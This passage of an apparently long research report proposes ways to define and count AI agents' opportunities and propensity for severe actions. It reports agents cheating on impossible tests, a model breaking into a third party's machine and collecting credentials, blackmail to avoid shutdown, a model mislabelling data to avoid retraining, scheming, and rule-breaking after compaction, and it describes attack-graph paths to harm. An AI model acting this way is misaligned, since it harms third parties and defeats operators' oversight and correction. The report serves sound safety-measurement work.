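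Wang and colleagues tested this first step by giving every agent the same access. They put 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on an offline network with a message board, and made the task impossible for half of them by sending their decryption keys to other agents. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for one. Across all runs, none of the 233 agents that had a key opened the board.

### When the agent has no acceptable way out

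An impossible task gives an agent less reason to break the rules if the agent can say that the task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* gives coding models tests that contradict the written specification, so the only way to pass is to cheat. According to Bouke, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of these tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a human. The benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so Bouke cautions that the option may have changed the model's behaviour in ways other than giving it an alternative to cheating.

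In one of the four break-ins that Anthropic examined, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and ran a command to abort, but the command failed because the test software was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it found the open internet connection, broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

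If the abort command had worked, the run would probably have ended before the break-in, even with the internet connection still open. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model kept trying to stop. An operator who gives a model a working way to give up may therefore prevent some of the same harm as closing off access would.

### Threats, values and other agents

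In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, models from several developers took harmful actions in simulated workplaces, often because of a threat to the model itself. Some blackmailed a user to prevent a shutdown, for example. The study's successor, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment that changes only the motive. Models had to label transcripts in which another model refused its operator's instructions, such as one to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

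Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when told that developers would use the transcripts labelled non-compliant to train such behaviour out of future models. The rate was 16.7% when it was told the same about transcripts labelled compliant, and 27.8% when no consequence was stated. The model could have given the wrong label just as easily in all three cases, so access cannot explain the difference. When the model was also given the option of declining to label, the 85.6% rate fell to 4.4%.

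Other developers' models mostly labelled the transcripts correctly even in the first version. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, though these rates can't be used to rank the developers because Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. The results show a problem with defining an opportunity to include a motive. The same sentence apparently gave some models a strong motive and others hardly any, so an analyst can't find a motive by inspecting the surroundings, as one can find a key.

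However, an analyst can find an *inducement*, which is a feature of the task or surroundings that could give an agent a reason to take the severe action. A shutdown threat, an impossible task and a statement of how a label will be used are inducements, whether or not a particular model responds to them.

Other agents may also supply a motive. OpenAI says the causes of the Hugging Face incident included impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that led other models away from their goal.

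Zhang and colleagues measured how much harm remains when the inducement is removed. Each of their 35 simulated workplace scenarios contains a threat to the agent's goals, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opening the agent could exploit. They removed the threat and the opening separately and had a language model judge whether the agent misbehaved. The first column below shows their results averaged over the ten models.

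| | Average of ten models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and opening | 24.3% | 62.1% | 18.5% |
| Opening only | 17.2% | 34.5% | 20.2% |
| Threat only | 8.0% | 34.9% | 5.0% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Removing the threat lowered the average by less than a third, so a definition that required a threat would leave out situations in which these models misbehaved 17% of the time. The definition of an opening may also be too narrow, since agents in the third row still misbehaved 8% of the time, evidently by finding other ways to do so once the planned opening was gone.

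*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in 400 scenarios, each built around a task that an agent should be able to complete honestly. It studied scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals that its operator would not want. Giving the agent an explicit long-term goal of its own increased scheming the most, but some scheming remained without a goal, pressure or hints. Pressure often led models to reason about scheming without acting on it. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed, so the remaining rate doesn't show how often models scheme in ordinary use.

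### Harm without a motive

Many real harms need no motive at all. The absence of an attacker in 62 of the 72 real-world incidents does not settle this, since the Hugging Face agents had no attacker behind them either. The causes that Wang and colleagues assigned are more informative:

| Main cause | Incidents, of 72 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | The agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount |
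| Unchecked authority | 21 | The agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would require a confirmation or limit |
| Goal overreach | 10 | The agent went beyond the scope of its task |
| Disregarded instruction | 7 | The agent broke an explicit rule from its user |
| Other causes | 11 | Various |

The first two causes account for 44 of the 72 incidents (61%), and neither requires the agent to have a goal beyond finishing its work. The split is approximate, since another model that relabelled the incidents without seeing the first labels chose the same cause for 55 of them.

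Researchers may disagree about motive partly because they study different incidents. In the wider collection of 199 incidents, which also includes demonstrations and tests, 21 of the 27 cases of goal overreach came from AI developers' evaluations, while 21 of the 25 wrong-target cases involved coding agents. Someone who reads mainly about evaluations will see agents trying to complete a task by any means, rather than the mistakes that make up most incidents in ordinary coding.

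It is also unclear what would satisfy a motive requirement. In the Replit rebuild, the agent has a good reason to run the tests, because it wants to check its fix, but no reason to wipe customers' records. If a reason to run the command is enough, the requirement excludes very little, since agents usually have some reason for the commands they run. If the agent needs a reason to cause the loss, the requirement excludes the Replit rebuild and probably the PocketOS deletion, along with most of the 44 incidents.

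Another problem with requiring a motive is that propensity should partly measure how often the model has one. Suppose a developer trains a model not to resist being replaced. A tester runs 1,000 episodes before the training and 1,000 after, each with a threat of replacement and a live key within reach. Before the training, the model has a motive to use the key in 500 episodes and does harm in 50. Afterward, it has a motive in 50 and does harm in 5. If an opportunity requires a motive, the propensity is 10% both times and the number of opportunities falls from 500 to 50, so the training appears to have made the surroundings safer rather than the model. If the definition leaves out motive, the model had 1,000 opportunities each time and its propensity fell from 5% to 0.5%, which correctly describes the effect of the training.

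Criminologists have treated motive and opportunity as separate for decades. Cohen and Felson (1979), in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian. They took offenders' motivation as given and studied the other two conditions. After the Second World War, Americans spent more time away from home and owned more goods that were easy to carry off, so burglary could rise even if no one became more inclined to commit it.

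In routine activity theory's terms, when an AI agent has access to a live database, the database is the target and a confirmation step is a guardian. The theory is a good precedent for measuring the agent's inclination separately from its surroundings. However, it does not fully model severe actions, because it concerns deliberate crime, and an agent that wipes a database while checking a bug fix is not a deliberate offender.

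### Pressure, forgotten rules and opportunity

In one experiment, Ying and colleagues varied whether the agent had an inducement, whether it had an opportunity, and whether its rules were still in view. They ran five models on six tasks, five times in each of the eight combinations, for 1,200 runs in total.

- For pressure, the prompt added urgency, such as a release deadline or a storage limit, without changing what the agent was allowed to do.
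- For forgotten rules, the software around the model replaced the agent's history partway through with a short summary. This is called compaction, and it is common in long tasks because a model can only take in so much text. The summary kept the goal and the progress so far but left out the prohibitions.
- For opportunity, an action that the operator had not authorised became executable after the agent had completed the approved steps.

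Their published rates imply these counts of runs in which the agent took the unauthorised action:

| | Low pressure | High pressure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opportunity | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0% |
| Opportunity, rules in view | 13 of 150 | 15 of 150 | 9.33% |
| Opportunity, rules forgotten | 74 of 150 | 91 of 150 | 55% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the definitions. The other rows show that losing the rules made an agent with an opportunity about six times as likely to take it.

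Ying and colleagues report that pressure raised the overall rate by 3.2 percentage points, from 14.5% to 17.7%. That figure includes the half of the runs that had no opportunity, where pressure could not have made any difference. In the runs with an opportunity, pressure raised the rate from 29% to 35%, twice the reported effect. The effect also differed between models. With the rules forgotten, pressure raised GPT-5.6-luna's rate from 36.7% to 63.3% and lowered MiniMax-M2.7's from 86.7% to 80%.

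Even the larger figure is modest, but the deadline was a weak reason to break a rule because an approved way to finish was always available. The experiment therefore shows little about how agents act when a task is impossible or when they are threatened with shutdown.

Ying and colleagues then tested ten new tasks, all with high pressure and an opportunity. Agents crossed the boundary in 62% of 250 runs when the summary left out the rules, and in none of 250 when the rules stayed in view. They were equally able to take the unauthorised action in both versions. To test whether compaction itself was the cause, the researchers wrote summaries that kept the rules for four of the ten tasks. Agents crossed the boundary in none of those 100 runs, compared with 87% when the summaries omitted the rules.

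On the original six tasks, agents broke a rule they could see in 28 of 300 runs, so the fall to zero does not mean that they always obey such rules.

### Does a forgotten rule belong to the opportunity or to the agent?

In one of the ten tasks, the operator asked an agent to prepare a plan for rolling back a failed software release. The agent was not allowed to carry out the rollback, and had to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. When the check failed, an agent whose summary kept these rules asked the owner for approval, while one whose summary omitted them rolled back the live system itself.

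The rollback command worked equally well for both agents. Assuming the rollback was harmful enough to count, they therefore had the same opportunity under the effect-based definition. The missing rule changed what the agent knew, which changed its propensity. Bouke likewise interprets the fall from 62% to 0% as a change in the probability of an attempt, because nothing in the environment would have blocked an attempt in either version.

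But blaming the language model alone would be unfair. The operator had asked only for a plan, while the summary without rules described the objective as recovering the live service. A careful employee with only that summary might also have gone ahead. Agents behaved well when the summary kept the rules, even though it used the same broader objective, so the broader wording was not enough to cause the harm. It may still have made the harm more likely once the rules were gone.

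An agent, as defined here, is the whole program and not just the model inside it. If a rule disappears when the agent compacts its history, the fault is therefore in the agent, even if neither the model nor its developer caused it. Wang and colleagues describe a real case involving an assistant built on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad access to a user's accounts. The assistant had been told to suggest deletions but not carry them out. It lost that instruction when it compacted its history, then deleted more than 200 emails. It had the same opportunity to delete them before and after the compaction. If the operator never stated a rule, the gap is instead in the agent's instructions.

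Reminding agents of the rules will prevent only some harms. METR (2026) describes agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. A rule also does little if the agent can't tell that an action breaks it. This may be why repeating the rule didn't prevent most of the harm in the incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated.

### Reporting propensity at each level of inducement

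The best compromise is to leave motive out of the definition, record the inducement as a separate variable, and give the propensity at each of its levels. With m standing for a level, the rate of harm becomes

P(harm) = P(O) × Σₘ [P(m | O) × P(harm | O and m)] + the remaining harm

The sign Σₘ means adding up the product in brackets over all the levels. In this invented example, an operator has records of 100,000 episodes in which an agent could reach a key to live data:

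| Inducement | Opportunities | Severe actions | Propensity, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task possible with approved access | 95,000 | 19 | 0.02% (0.013% to 0.031%) |
| Task impossible, agent can stop and report it | 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% (0.1% to 0.4%) |
| Task impossible, no working way to stop | 1,000 | 30 | 3% (2.1% to 4.3%) |
| All | 100,000 | 57 | 0.057% |

Suppose a software update then breaks the stop command, so that all 5,000 impossible tasks fall into the third row. The forecast for the next 100,000 opportunities is 169 severe actions, 19 from the possible tasks and 150 from the impossible ones. An analyst who had recorded only access would forecast 57 again, and might later conclude that the agent had become three times as dangerous. An analyst who had counted only the impossible tasks as opportunities would have left out a third of the past severe actions.

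Separate levels also make test results easier to use. Testers often stage impossible tasks because agents misbehave more on them. A tester who staged only tasks from the third row would measure a propensity of 3%, 150 times the rate on possible tasks. An analyst comparing two models should use the same level for both or apply both sets of rates to the same mix of levels. Otherwise, the model with the harder tasks will look worse than it is.

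The levels should describe circumstances that someone can check without knowing what the agent did or what it wrote about its reasons, such as whether the task was possible within the rules, whether the agent had a working way to stop, whether anyone had threatened it or promised it something, and whether its rules were still in view. For past episodes, it can be hard to establish even whether the task was possible. Bouke found that the task was impossible within the approved scope in 6 of 22 public incidents, but could not tell in another 9. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks arise in deployment. A table will therefore often need a row for episodes in which the inducement is unknown.

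An inducement can also appear partway through an episode, as it did when the early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target. That task was possible at first and then became impossible, which a single label for the whole run can't show. The record should therefore include the step at which the inducement appeared, so that an analyst can tell whether it came before or after the severe action.

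## Is an opportunity all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

Even with the same inducement, opportunities can differ greatly in how many steps the severe action takes. Suppose one agent could wipe a live database by running its project's tests. A second would first have to find a key in an unrelated folder, and a third would have to find the key and then give itself administrator rights. All three have an opportunity under the definition so far, because a script could wipe the database in each environment, but few people would expect the three agents to do so equally often.

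A yes-or-no definition lets analysts count opportunities. The reckless script either destroys the data or doesn't, so two analysts who run it in the same environment should agree on whether there was an opportunity, and they need only one propensity to calculate the rate of harm. But, as with shell access, a single propensity averages over unlike cases.

### What a grade could measure

An opportunity can be worse than another in at least four ways:

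- Ease is how little the agent has to find, obtain or overcome before the harm happens.
- Size is how much damage the action could do, and to how many people.
- Reversibility is how far, and how quickly, someone could repair the damage.
- Oversight is whether a person or a program could still stop the action at the moment the agent takes it.

How easy an action is, how many people it affects, what safeguards stand in the way and whether it can be undone all vary independently. At PocketOS, an agent needed only one command to delete data, with no confirmation step. The deletion affected every customer, but Railway could restore the data. An agent that emails one patient's test results to a stranger does less damage overall, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

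*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) distinguishes several of these. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt they would lose and the amount outstanding. The paper's equivalent for one agent multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads. Nagaraj and Lee treat irreversible harm separately. They prove that if review cannot intercept an irreversible action, no amount of detection or repair can replace prevention. A combined score that let good monitoring offset irreversibility would be misleading for such actions.

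### Changing one dimension at a time

Grading opportunities is only useful for forecasting if agents behave differently at different grades. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AURA-Eval* by editing 157 records of agents at work, none of which involved an attacker. They cut each record off at a risky decision, changed one feature of the situation, and asked a model for its next thought and action. In one record, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight while it is running video-editing software. In the edited version, it is running a monitor for an intensive care unit.

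The edits in *AURA-Eval* cover six features. Four concern the size of the harm: how harmful the action's direct output is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how much else depends on them. The other two are oversight and reversibility; ease is not included. A panel of three language models judges whether each response is safe, which gives a rate of unsafe actions for each kind of edit. *AURA-Eval* does not give a situation a numerical score on any feature.

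Removing oversight had a larger effect than increasing the number of people or things affected. When nobody could review the action before it took effect, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases (52%) in which they had acted safely in the original situation. When more people or things were affected, this happened in 14 of 78 cases (18%). Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice, but chance would affect both comparisons and so probably explains little of the difference between them.

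Comparing an edited situation with the original is better evidence than the average rates of unsafe action, which give a different impression at 60% for the oversight edits and 57% for the scale edits. Each edit suits only some of the records, so the averages also reflect which situations Shang and colleagues could edit that way.

Even that comparison may involve more than oversight, because advance approval changes what the agent is allowed to do as well as who is watching. In one case, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company went ahead once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. Still, the result suggests that oversight affects how often agents attempt harm as well as the boundary yield (the chance that an attempt takes effect). Analysts should therefore record the oversight at each opportunity, even when counting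 opportunities with the safeguards switched off.

### How other fields grade

Computer security and car safety both have long-established grading schemes, but they grade different things. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), usually called CVSS, rates flaws in software. FIRST is a non-profit organisation that supports computer security teams. CVSS has five "exploitability" metrics, which describe how easily an attacker could use a flaw:

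| Metric | What it rates | Levels, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Anywhere on the network; a neighbouring network; on the machine; physically present |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker has to get round a security measure | No; yes |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on particular conditions, such as the timing of two processes | No; yes |
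| Privileges required | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None; ordinary user; administrator |
| User interaction | What another person has to do | Nothing; ordinary use; a deliberate step |

The ratings do not depend on who the attacker is. FIRST tells analysts to assume the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and to rate complexity without regard to the attacker's skill. Separate metrics rate the damage, and the likelihood of an attack belongs to another group of metrics, which analysts update as reports of attacks come in. Ease of recovery has its own optional metric, which does not affect the score.

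CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, combines three of the metrics without arithmetic in its *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*. A flaw is in the high class if an attacker can exploit it over the network, with no privileges and no help from a user. It is in the low class if it requires physical access or meets none of those three conditions. Everything else is medium. Of the 36 possible combinations, 1 is high, 18 are medium and 17 are low.

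The rule fits PocketOS reasonably well, even though a stray key is not a software flaw. The agent reached Railway over the network and needed no extra rights or help from anyone, so the opportunity would be high. If a person had had to approve the deletion, it would have been medium. The attack vector is less suitable for agents, because FIRST treats network access as worse partly because more attackers have it, and that reason doesn't apply when the analyst is assessing one agent.

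ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades how common a dangerous situation is. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) quotes its definition of exposure as being in a situation "that can be hazardous if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". For example, a car on a wet road is exposed to the danger of a brake fault whether or not the brakes fail. ISO (2018) suggests two ways to choose an exposure class:

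| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2, low | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3, medium | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4, high | Over 10% | Almost every drive |

Another class, E0, covers situations too unlikely to pursue, such as an aeroplane landing on a motorway. The duration and frequency columns can give different classes for the same situation. Driving in reverse takes up under 1% of operating time but happens on almost every drive, so it is E2 by duration and E4 by frequency. A live key within an agent's reach for two steps of every episode raises the same difficulty, and the number of steps needs to be treated separately.

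In the ISO standard, the frequency of a dangerous event depends on exposure and on how often the part fails. The classification leaves out the failure rate because its purpose is to decide how reliable the part has to be. It also rates each part without its built-in safety mechanisms. Exposure therefore corresponds to P(O), and the failure rate corresponds to propensity. CVSS exploitability describes how easy a particular opportunity is to exploit. A graded estimate for agents needs both exposure and ease, because it depends on how easy each opportunity is to exploit and how many there are at each level of ease.

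### Adding up the grades

Let g stand for a grade of opportunity. The rate of harm is then

P(harm) = Σ [P(g) × P(harm | g)] + the remaining harm

where the sum runs over all the grades. In this invented example, an operator has 100,000 episodes and no harm arises without an opportunity:

| Grade | Episodes | Propensity | Expected severe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |
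| Medium | 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 |
| High | 200 | 1 in 50 | 4.0 |
| All | 100,000 | | 6.6 |

An analyst who wants a yes-or-no definition has to choose a cut-off. Counting every opportunity graded low or higher gives 10,000 opportunities and a propensity of 0.066%. Counting only those graded high gives 200 opportunities and a propensity of 2%, about 30 times as high for the same agent on the same machines, but leaves out 2.6 of the 6.6 expected harms.

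The choice of cut-off matters for forecasts when the mix of opportunities changes. Suppose that 200 low opportunities become high, for instance because the operator stops requiring administrator rights. Or suppose instead that 3,600 low opportunities become medium. The forecasts below assume that harms outside each definition stay as common as before:

| Definition | Opportunities | Propensity | Forecast if high doubles to 400 | Forecast if medium triples to 5,400 |
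|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 10,000 | 0.066% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Medium and above | 2,000 | 0.29% | 7.2 | 17.0 |
| High only | 200 | 2% | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| All three grades | 10,000 | One for each grade | 10.6 | 9.8 |

If the propensity at each grade stays the same, the last row is correct in both cases. Neither change affects the estimate from the lowest cut-off, because the total number of opportunities stays at 10,000. Using the middle cut-off overstates the effect of the new medium opportunities, because the propensity applied to them comes mostly from the high grade. The highest cut-off works well in the first case only because the change happened to affect the grade it counts.

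Grades also make it easier to decide where to test. A tester who stages high opportunities should see a severe action about once in 50 runs, which is feasible. With low opportunities, a severe action would occur about once in 10,000 runs, so the operator's records are probably the only practical source of data for that grade.

Those records may give only an imprecise estimate of the propensity. If they showed 1 severe action in the 8,000 low-grade opportunities, the 95% interval for the propensity would run from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 1,400. Low-grade opportunities could then contribute anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 6 harms per 100,000 episodes. Splitting the data into more grades makes the estimates even less precise. Four dimensions with three levels each would produce 81 combinations, most of which would contain no severe actions.

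The sum counts all severe actions equally, however much damage they do. To estimate losses, the analyst multiplies each grade's expected number of severe actions by the average loss per action, then adds the results. Suppose the high and medium opportunities put test customers' data at risk, at $10,000 per incident, while the low ones put the company's main database at risk, at $1 million. The low grade then accounts for $800,000 of an expected loss of $858,000, although it produces only 0.8 of the 6.6 severe actions. Opportunities should be graded by ease, with the size of the loss recorded separately, because a single "danger" score would hide this difference.

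### False precision and misused ranks

A grade can look more exact than the judgement behind it. CVSS scores, for example, run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. To produce them, FIRST grouped about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to rank the sets by severity, and fitted the ranking to the scale. FIRST then adjusts the scores within each set by an amount intended to be no larger than the uncertainty in the ranking. So a difference of 0.1 between two flaws may mean very little. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* avoids this problem by giving only a qualitative rating, such as medium or high.

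Scores calculated from the grades' ranks are arbitrary, because the grades have an order but no set numerical values. If an analyst numbers the grades 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies each number by the episodes in that grade, the example gives 8,000 + 3,600 + 600 = 12,200 points. The high grade gets 5% of the points, although it produces 61% of the expected harm. With the numbers 1, 10 and 100, it would get 43% of the points.

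The graded sum avoids this mistake because it never uses a grade's rank as a quantity. "High" is only a label for a group of episodes, and the analyst multiplies that group's share by its measured propensity. The sum would still be correct if the low grade had the highest propensity, though that would suggest the criteria needed revision.

Arithmetic with ranks can be legitimate if the steps between them have a known size. ISO uses a table to combine exposure with severity and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). The table gives the same results as adding the three class numbers, with totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 corresponding to safety levels A, B, C and D, where D is the strictest. Adding makes sense for exposure and controllability because each class is about ten times the one below it, so adding the class numbers amounts to multiplying the probabilities.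 The severity classes, which run from light to fatal injuries, have no such fixed ratio, so including them in the sum is a matter of judgement.

A scheme like this can also understate danger when situations are divided too finely. Suppose a fault is dangerous during 12% of driving time, which is class E4. With the worst severity and controllability, it needs level D. If an engineer splits the 12% into 15 situations of 0.8% each, each is E2 and needs only level B, although the danger is the same. ISO warns against this and recommends combining similar situations. The graded sum is less vulnerable because the shares still add up to 12% however finely someone divides them. But an operator who divided opportunities finely and reported only the largest class could still make a deployment look safer.

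ISO also tells engineers to choose the higher class when in reasonable doubt. That is sensible for deciding how safe a brake should be, but it distorts an estimate of propensity. If an analyst moved 200 doubtful low opportunities into the high grade, that grade would hold 400 episodes but still about 4 expected harms, so its propensity would fall from 2% to 1%. An analyst who applied the 1% to a deployment with 200 clearly high opportunities would forecast half the true number of harms. For estimation, it seems better to put doubtful cases in a separate group.

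### Keeping temptation out of the grade

A more basic objection is that grading opportunities may bring propensity back into the definition. An analyst who rates an opportunity "high" because it looks tempting is predicting what the agent will do. As with a motive requirement, training the model to ignore such opportunities would then seem to make the operator's machines safer, even though it changed only the model.

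The solution is to grade by circumstances that an analyst can check before the episode starts. For wiping a live database, three classes of ease might be enough:

| Grade | Written criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | A normal step of the task would wipe the data | The test suite uses the live database |
| Medium | The agent would have to use access that the task does not call for | A live key sits in an unrelated file |
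| Low | The agent would also have to get round a restriction, by a known method | The key works only after the agent gives itself administrator rights |

An episode gets one of these grades only if it passes the yes-or-no test, in which a script causes the harm with the named safeguards turned off. An episode with several opportunities gets the grade of the easiest one. Oversight, size, reversibility and inducement go in separate columns, and an analyst with enough data can subdivide a grade by any of them.

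An analyst can choose criteria because they seem likely to predict behaviour without making the grading circular. For example, Jaipersaud and Creager's model did harm much less often when it had to find out more for itself, which is a reason to expect that ease matters. The grading would be circular if the analyst looked at which agents did harm and then raised the grades of those episodes. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the criteria in advance and grading each episode without seeing how it ended. Written criteria alone don't establish how well separate analysts would agree on the grades.

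## How should multi-step opportunities be counted?

Grading opportunities by ease leaves open when each one begins. For a harm that takes several steps, the choice of starting point can change the count a thousandfold. In this invented example, an agent has to free up storage in a test account at a cloud provider, and it can destroy a company's live data in four steps:

1. It opens a settings folder that has nothing to do with its task.
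2. It loads a key from the folder.
3. It uses the key to sign in to a second account, which holds live data.
4. It deletes the largest block of storage in the account.

Each step is harmless on its own. Opening the folder, loading the key and signing in change no data, and deleting the largest block is a sensible way to free up space in the test account. Suppose the agent can take the first step in 1,000,000 episodes, and it takes each step in 10% of the episodes that reach it. Then 1,000 episodes reach the last step and 100 end in harm.

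| Next step when the opportunity begins | Opportunities | Severe actions | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the folder | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Load the key | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sign in to the live account | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Delete the data | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Counting from the first step lets an operator estimate the losses in a deployment, since another million episodes on similar machines should produce about 100. Counting from the last step measures how often the agent goes ahead when it is one command away from harm, which helps in deciding where to put an alarm. Over a million episodes, an alarm that sounds when an agent signs in to the live account would go off 1,000 times, and a loss would follow one time in ten. An alarm on the folder would go off 100,000 times, and a loss would follow one time in a thousand.

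Counting opportunities at the last step is a poor way to judge a model, because the agent's own earlier actions determine whether it gets there. If training halved the chance that the agent opens the folder, the losses would halve too. The propensity counted from the start would fall to 1 in 20,000, but counting at the last step would leave it at 10% and reduce the opportunities to 500, which is the same misleading result that a motive requirement gives.

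### Episodes, tool calls, decision points and paths

The analyst also has to choose which unit to count. Suppose every episode in the example contains 20 tool calls, and the folder holds two working keys instead of one, but the agent does harm just as often. A decision point is a moment when the agent could take the next step towards the harm, and a complete path is one full route to it.

| Unit | Number in the records | Severe actions per unit |
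|---|---|---|
| Episode | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tool call | 20,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Decision point | 1,111,000 | 1 in 11,110 |
| Complete path | 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

An agent can lower its rate per tool call by making more harmless calls, and an operator can lower the rate per path by leaving more keys within the agent's reach. The rate per episode avoids both problems, but it counts a 5-step episode the same as a 500-step one and doesn't show where in the episode things went wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting violations by step and by episode, along with the number of steps before the first one.

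Testers can save time by starting each run at the decision point. If that is the last step, they see a severe action about once in 10 runs instead of once in 10,000. But the agent has to arrive there with a realistic history. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless and only the combination does harm. In one, the agent books a spa session for a woman. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The shortest route takes 10 to 12 steps, and only the final confirmation does the harm.

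When Zhou and colleagues showed models the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed, models with reasoning on answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. When the same models worked through the screens as agents, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. A tester who presented all the facts together at the decision point would therefore have badly underestimated the danger. In another experiment, the researchers restored runs at the page just before the confirmation and asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash whether to go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the key fact about the person was on the site's record, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read that fact in an email several screens earlier.

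Researchers have not agreed on a unit for counting opportunities. Bouke found 17 units in 102 evaluations, ranging from a tool call to a minute of elapsed time, even after merging different names for the same unit. Of the 102 evaluations, 53 counted only whole runs or stated no limit in the unit they used, though some of these also used units among the 17. When a second reader coded a sample of 30 evaluations, the two readings agreed on the unit only half the time. Rates per call, per turn and per minute are not comparable, since one turn may contain several calls and a slow model may make only one call in a minute.

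The episode is the best main unit for forecasting harm, because operators can count episodes in advance and the agent's actions don't change the count. An episode contains an opportunity if at least one complete path to the harm is open from the start. The record should also include the steps the agent took along that path, because they show where an operator could have stopped the agent.

### Finding the paths

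Computer-security researchers find such paths with attack graphs. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines an attack graph as a representation of every way an intruder could get from a system's starting state to a goal, such as administrative control of a critical machine. Each point is a state of the system, and each arrow is an action. An action is possible in a state if its preconditions hold there, and its effects produce the next state. In the storage example, the precondition for signing in to the live account is a loaded key, and the effect is access to the live data.

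With a limit of K steps, the existence test from earlier becomes a question of reachability:

opportunity(E) = in environment E, some path of at most K steps leads from the start to the harm

Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, show why a list of weaknesses is not enough. In their example, a malicious user at a workstation wants full control of a database server, and a file server sits on the same network. There are three paths, of three, four and five steps. On the four-step path, the user:

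1. takes over the file server through a flaw in its remote sign-in service;
2. uses the file server to plant a list of trusted machines on the database server;
3. opens a command line on the database server, which no longer asks for a password;
4. exploits a flaw there to gain full rights.

An analyst could count eight distinct exploits, three paths or one reachable goal in this network. Blocking the file server's remote sign-in service removes only the four-step path. All three paths end with the same flaw on the database server, so repairing it removes them all. The number of paths is therefore a poor guide to the work needed to make the network safe.

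An attack graph shows what a determined intruder could do, so it helps to estimate P(O) but not propensity. Large graphs are also hard to compute. According to Singhal and Ou, tools keep them manageable by assuming that attacks are monotonic, meaning that an attacker never loses access already gained. This assumption can fail for agents, as it did when the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 closed a path by cutting off its own target.

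In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar graph for agents from 914 tools in 30 simulated services. A language model drew an arrow from one tool to another wherever it judged that an effect of the first could meet a precondition of the second. In their example, a user asks the agent to email this week's report to the client contact in a shared document. The agent makes five calls to read the document, look up the contact, list the files, export the report and send the email. The software allows all five, so the agent sends an internal report outside the company.

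The researchers turned paths from the graph into test scenarios, 250 for each of four models. The share of scenarios that ended in harm ranged from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2. These figures are not propensities, because an arrow in the graph means only that one tool may enable another. Jung and colleagues found that unmet preconditions blocked some paths. To measure a propensity, an analyst would first have to run a reckless script through each scenario and discard those where it failed.

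### Harmless skills that do harm together

Agents increasingly load *skills*, which are reusable packages of procedures for jobs such as auditing files or managing access. Reviewers usually check each skill separately. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, argue that they should check paths through several skills, because one skill's output can become another's target or justification. They split the risk of a path in two:

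P(harm by a path) = P(agent follows the path) × P(harm | agent follows the path)

They tested three ways for harm to arise and averaged the results over several models:

| Mechanism | What the harmless skill or context contributes | Harm rate in the comparison condition | Harm rate with the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | A target that another skill then acts on | 0% to 1.4% | 33.6% |
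| Trust transfer | A favourable review of something the agent then installs | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Authorisation confusion | Advice that the agent treats as approval | 15.7% | 34.0% |

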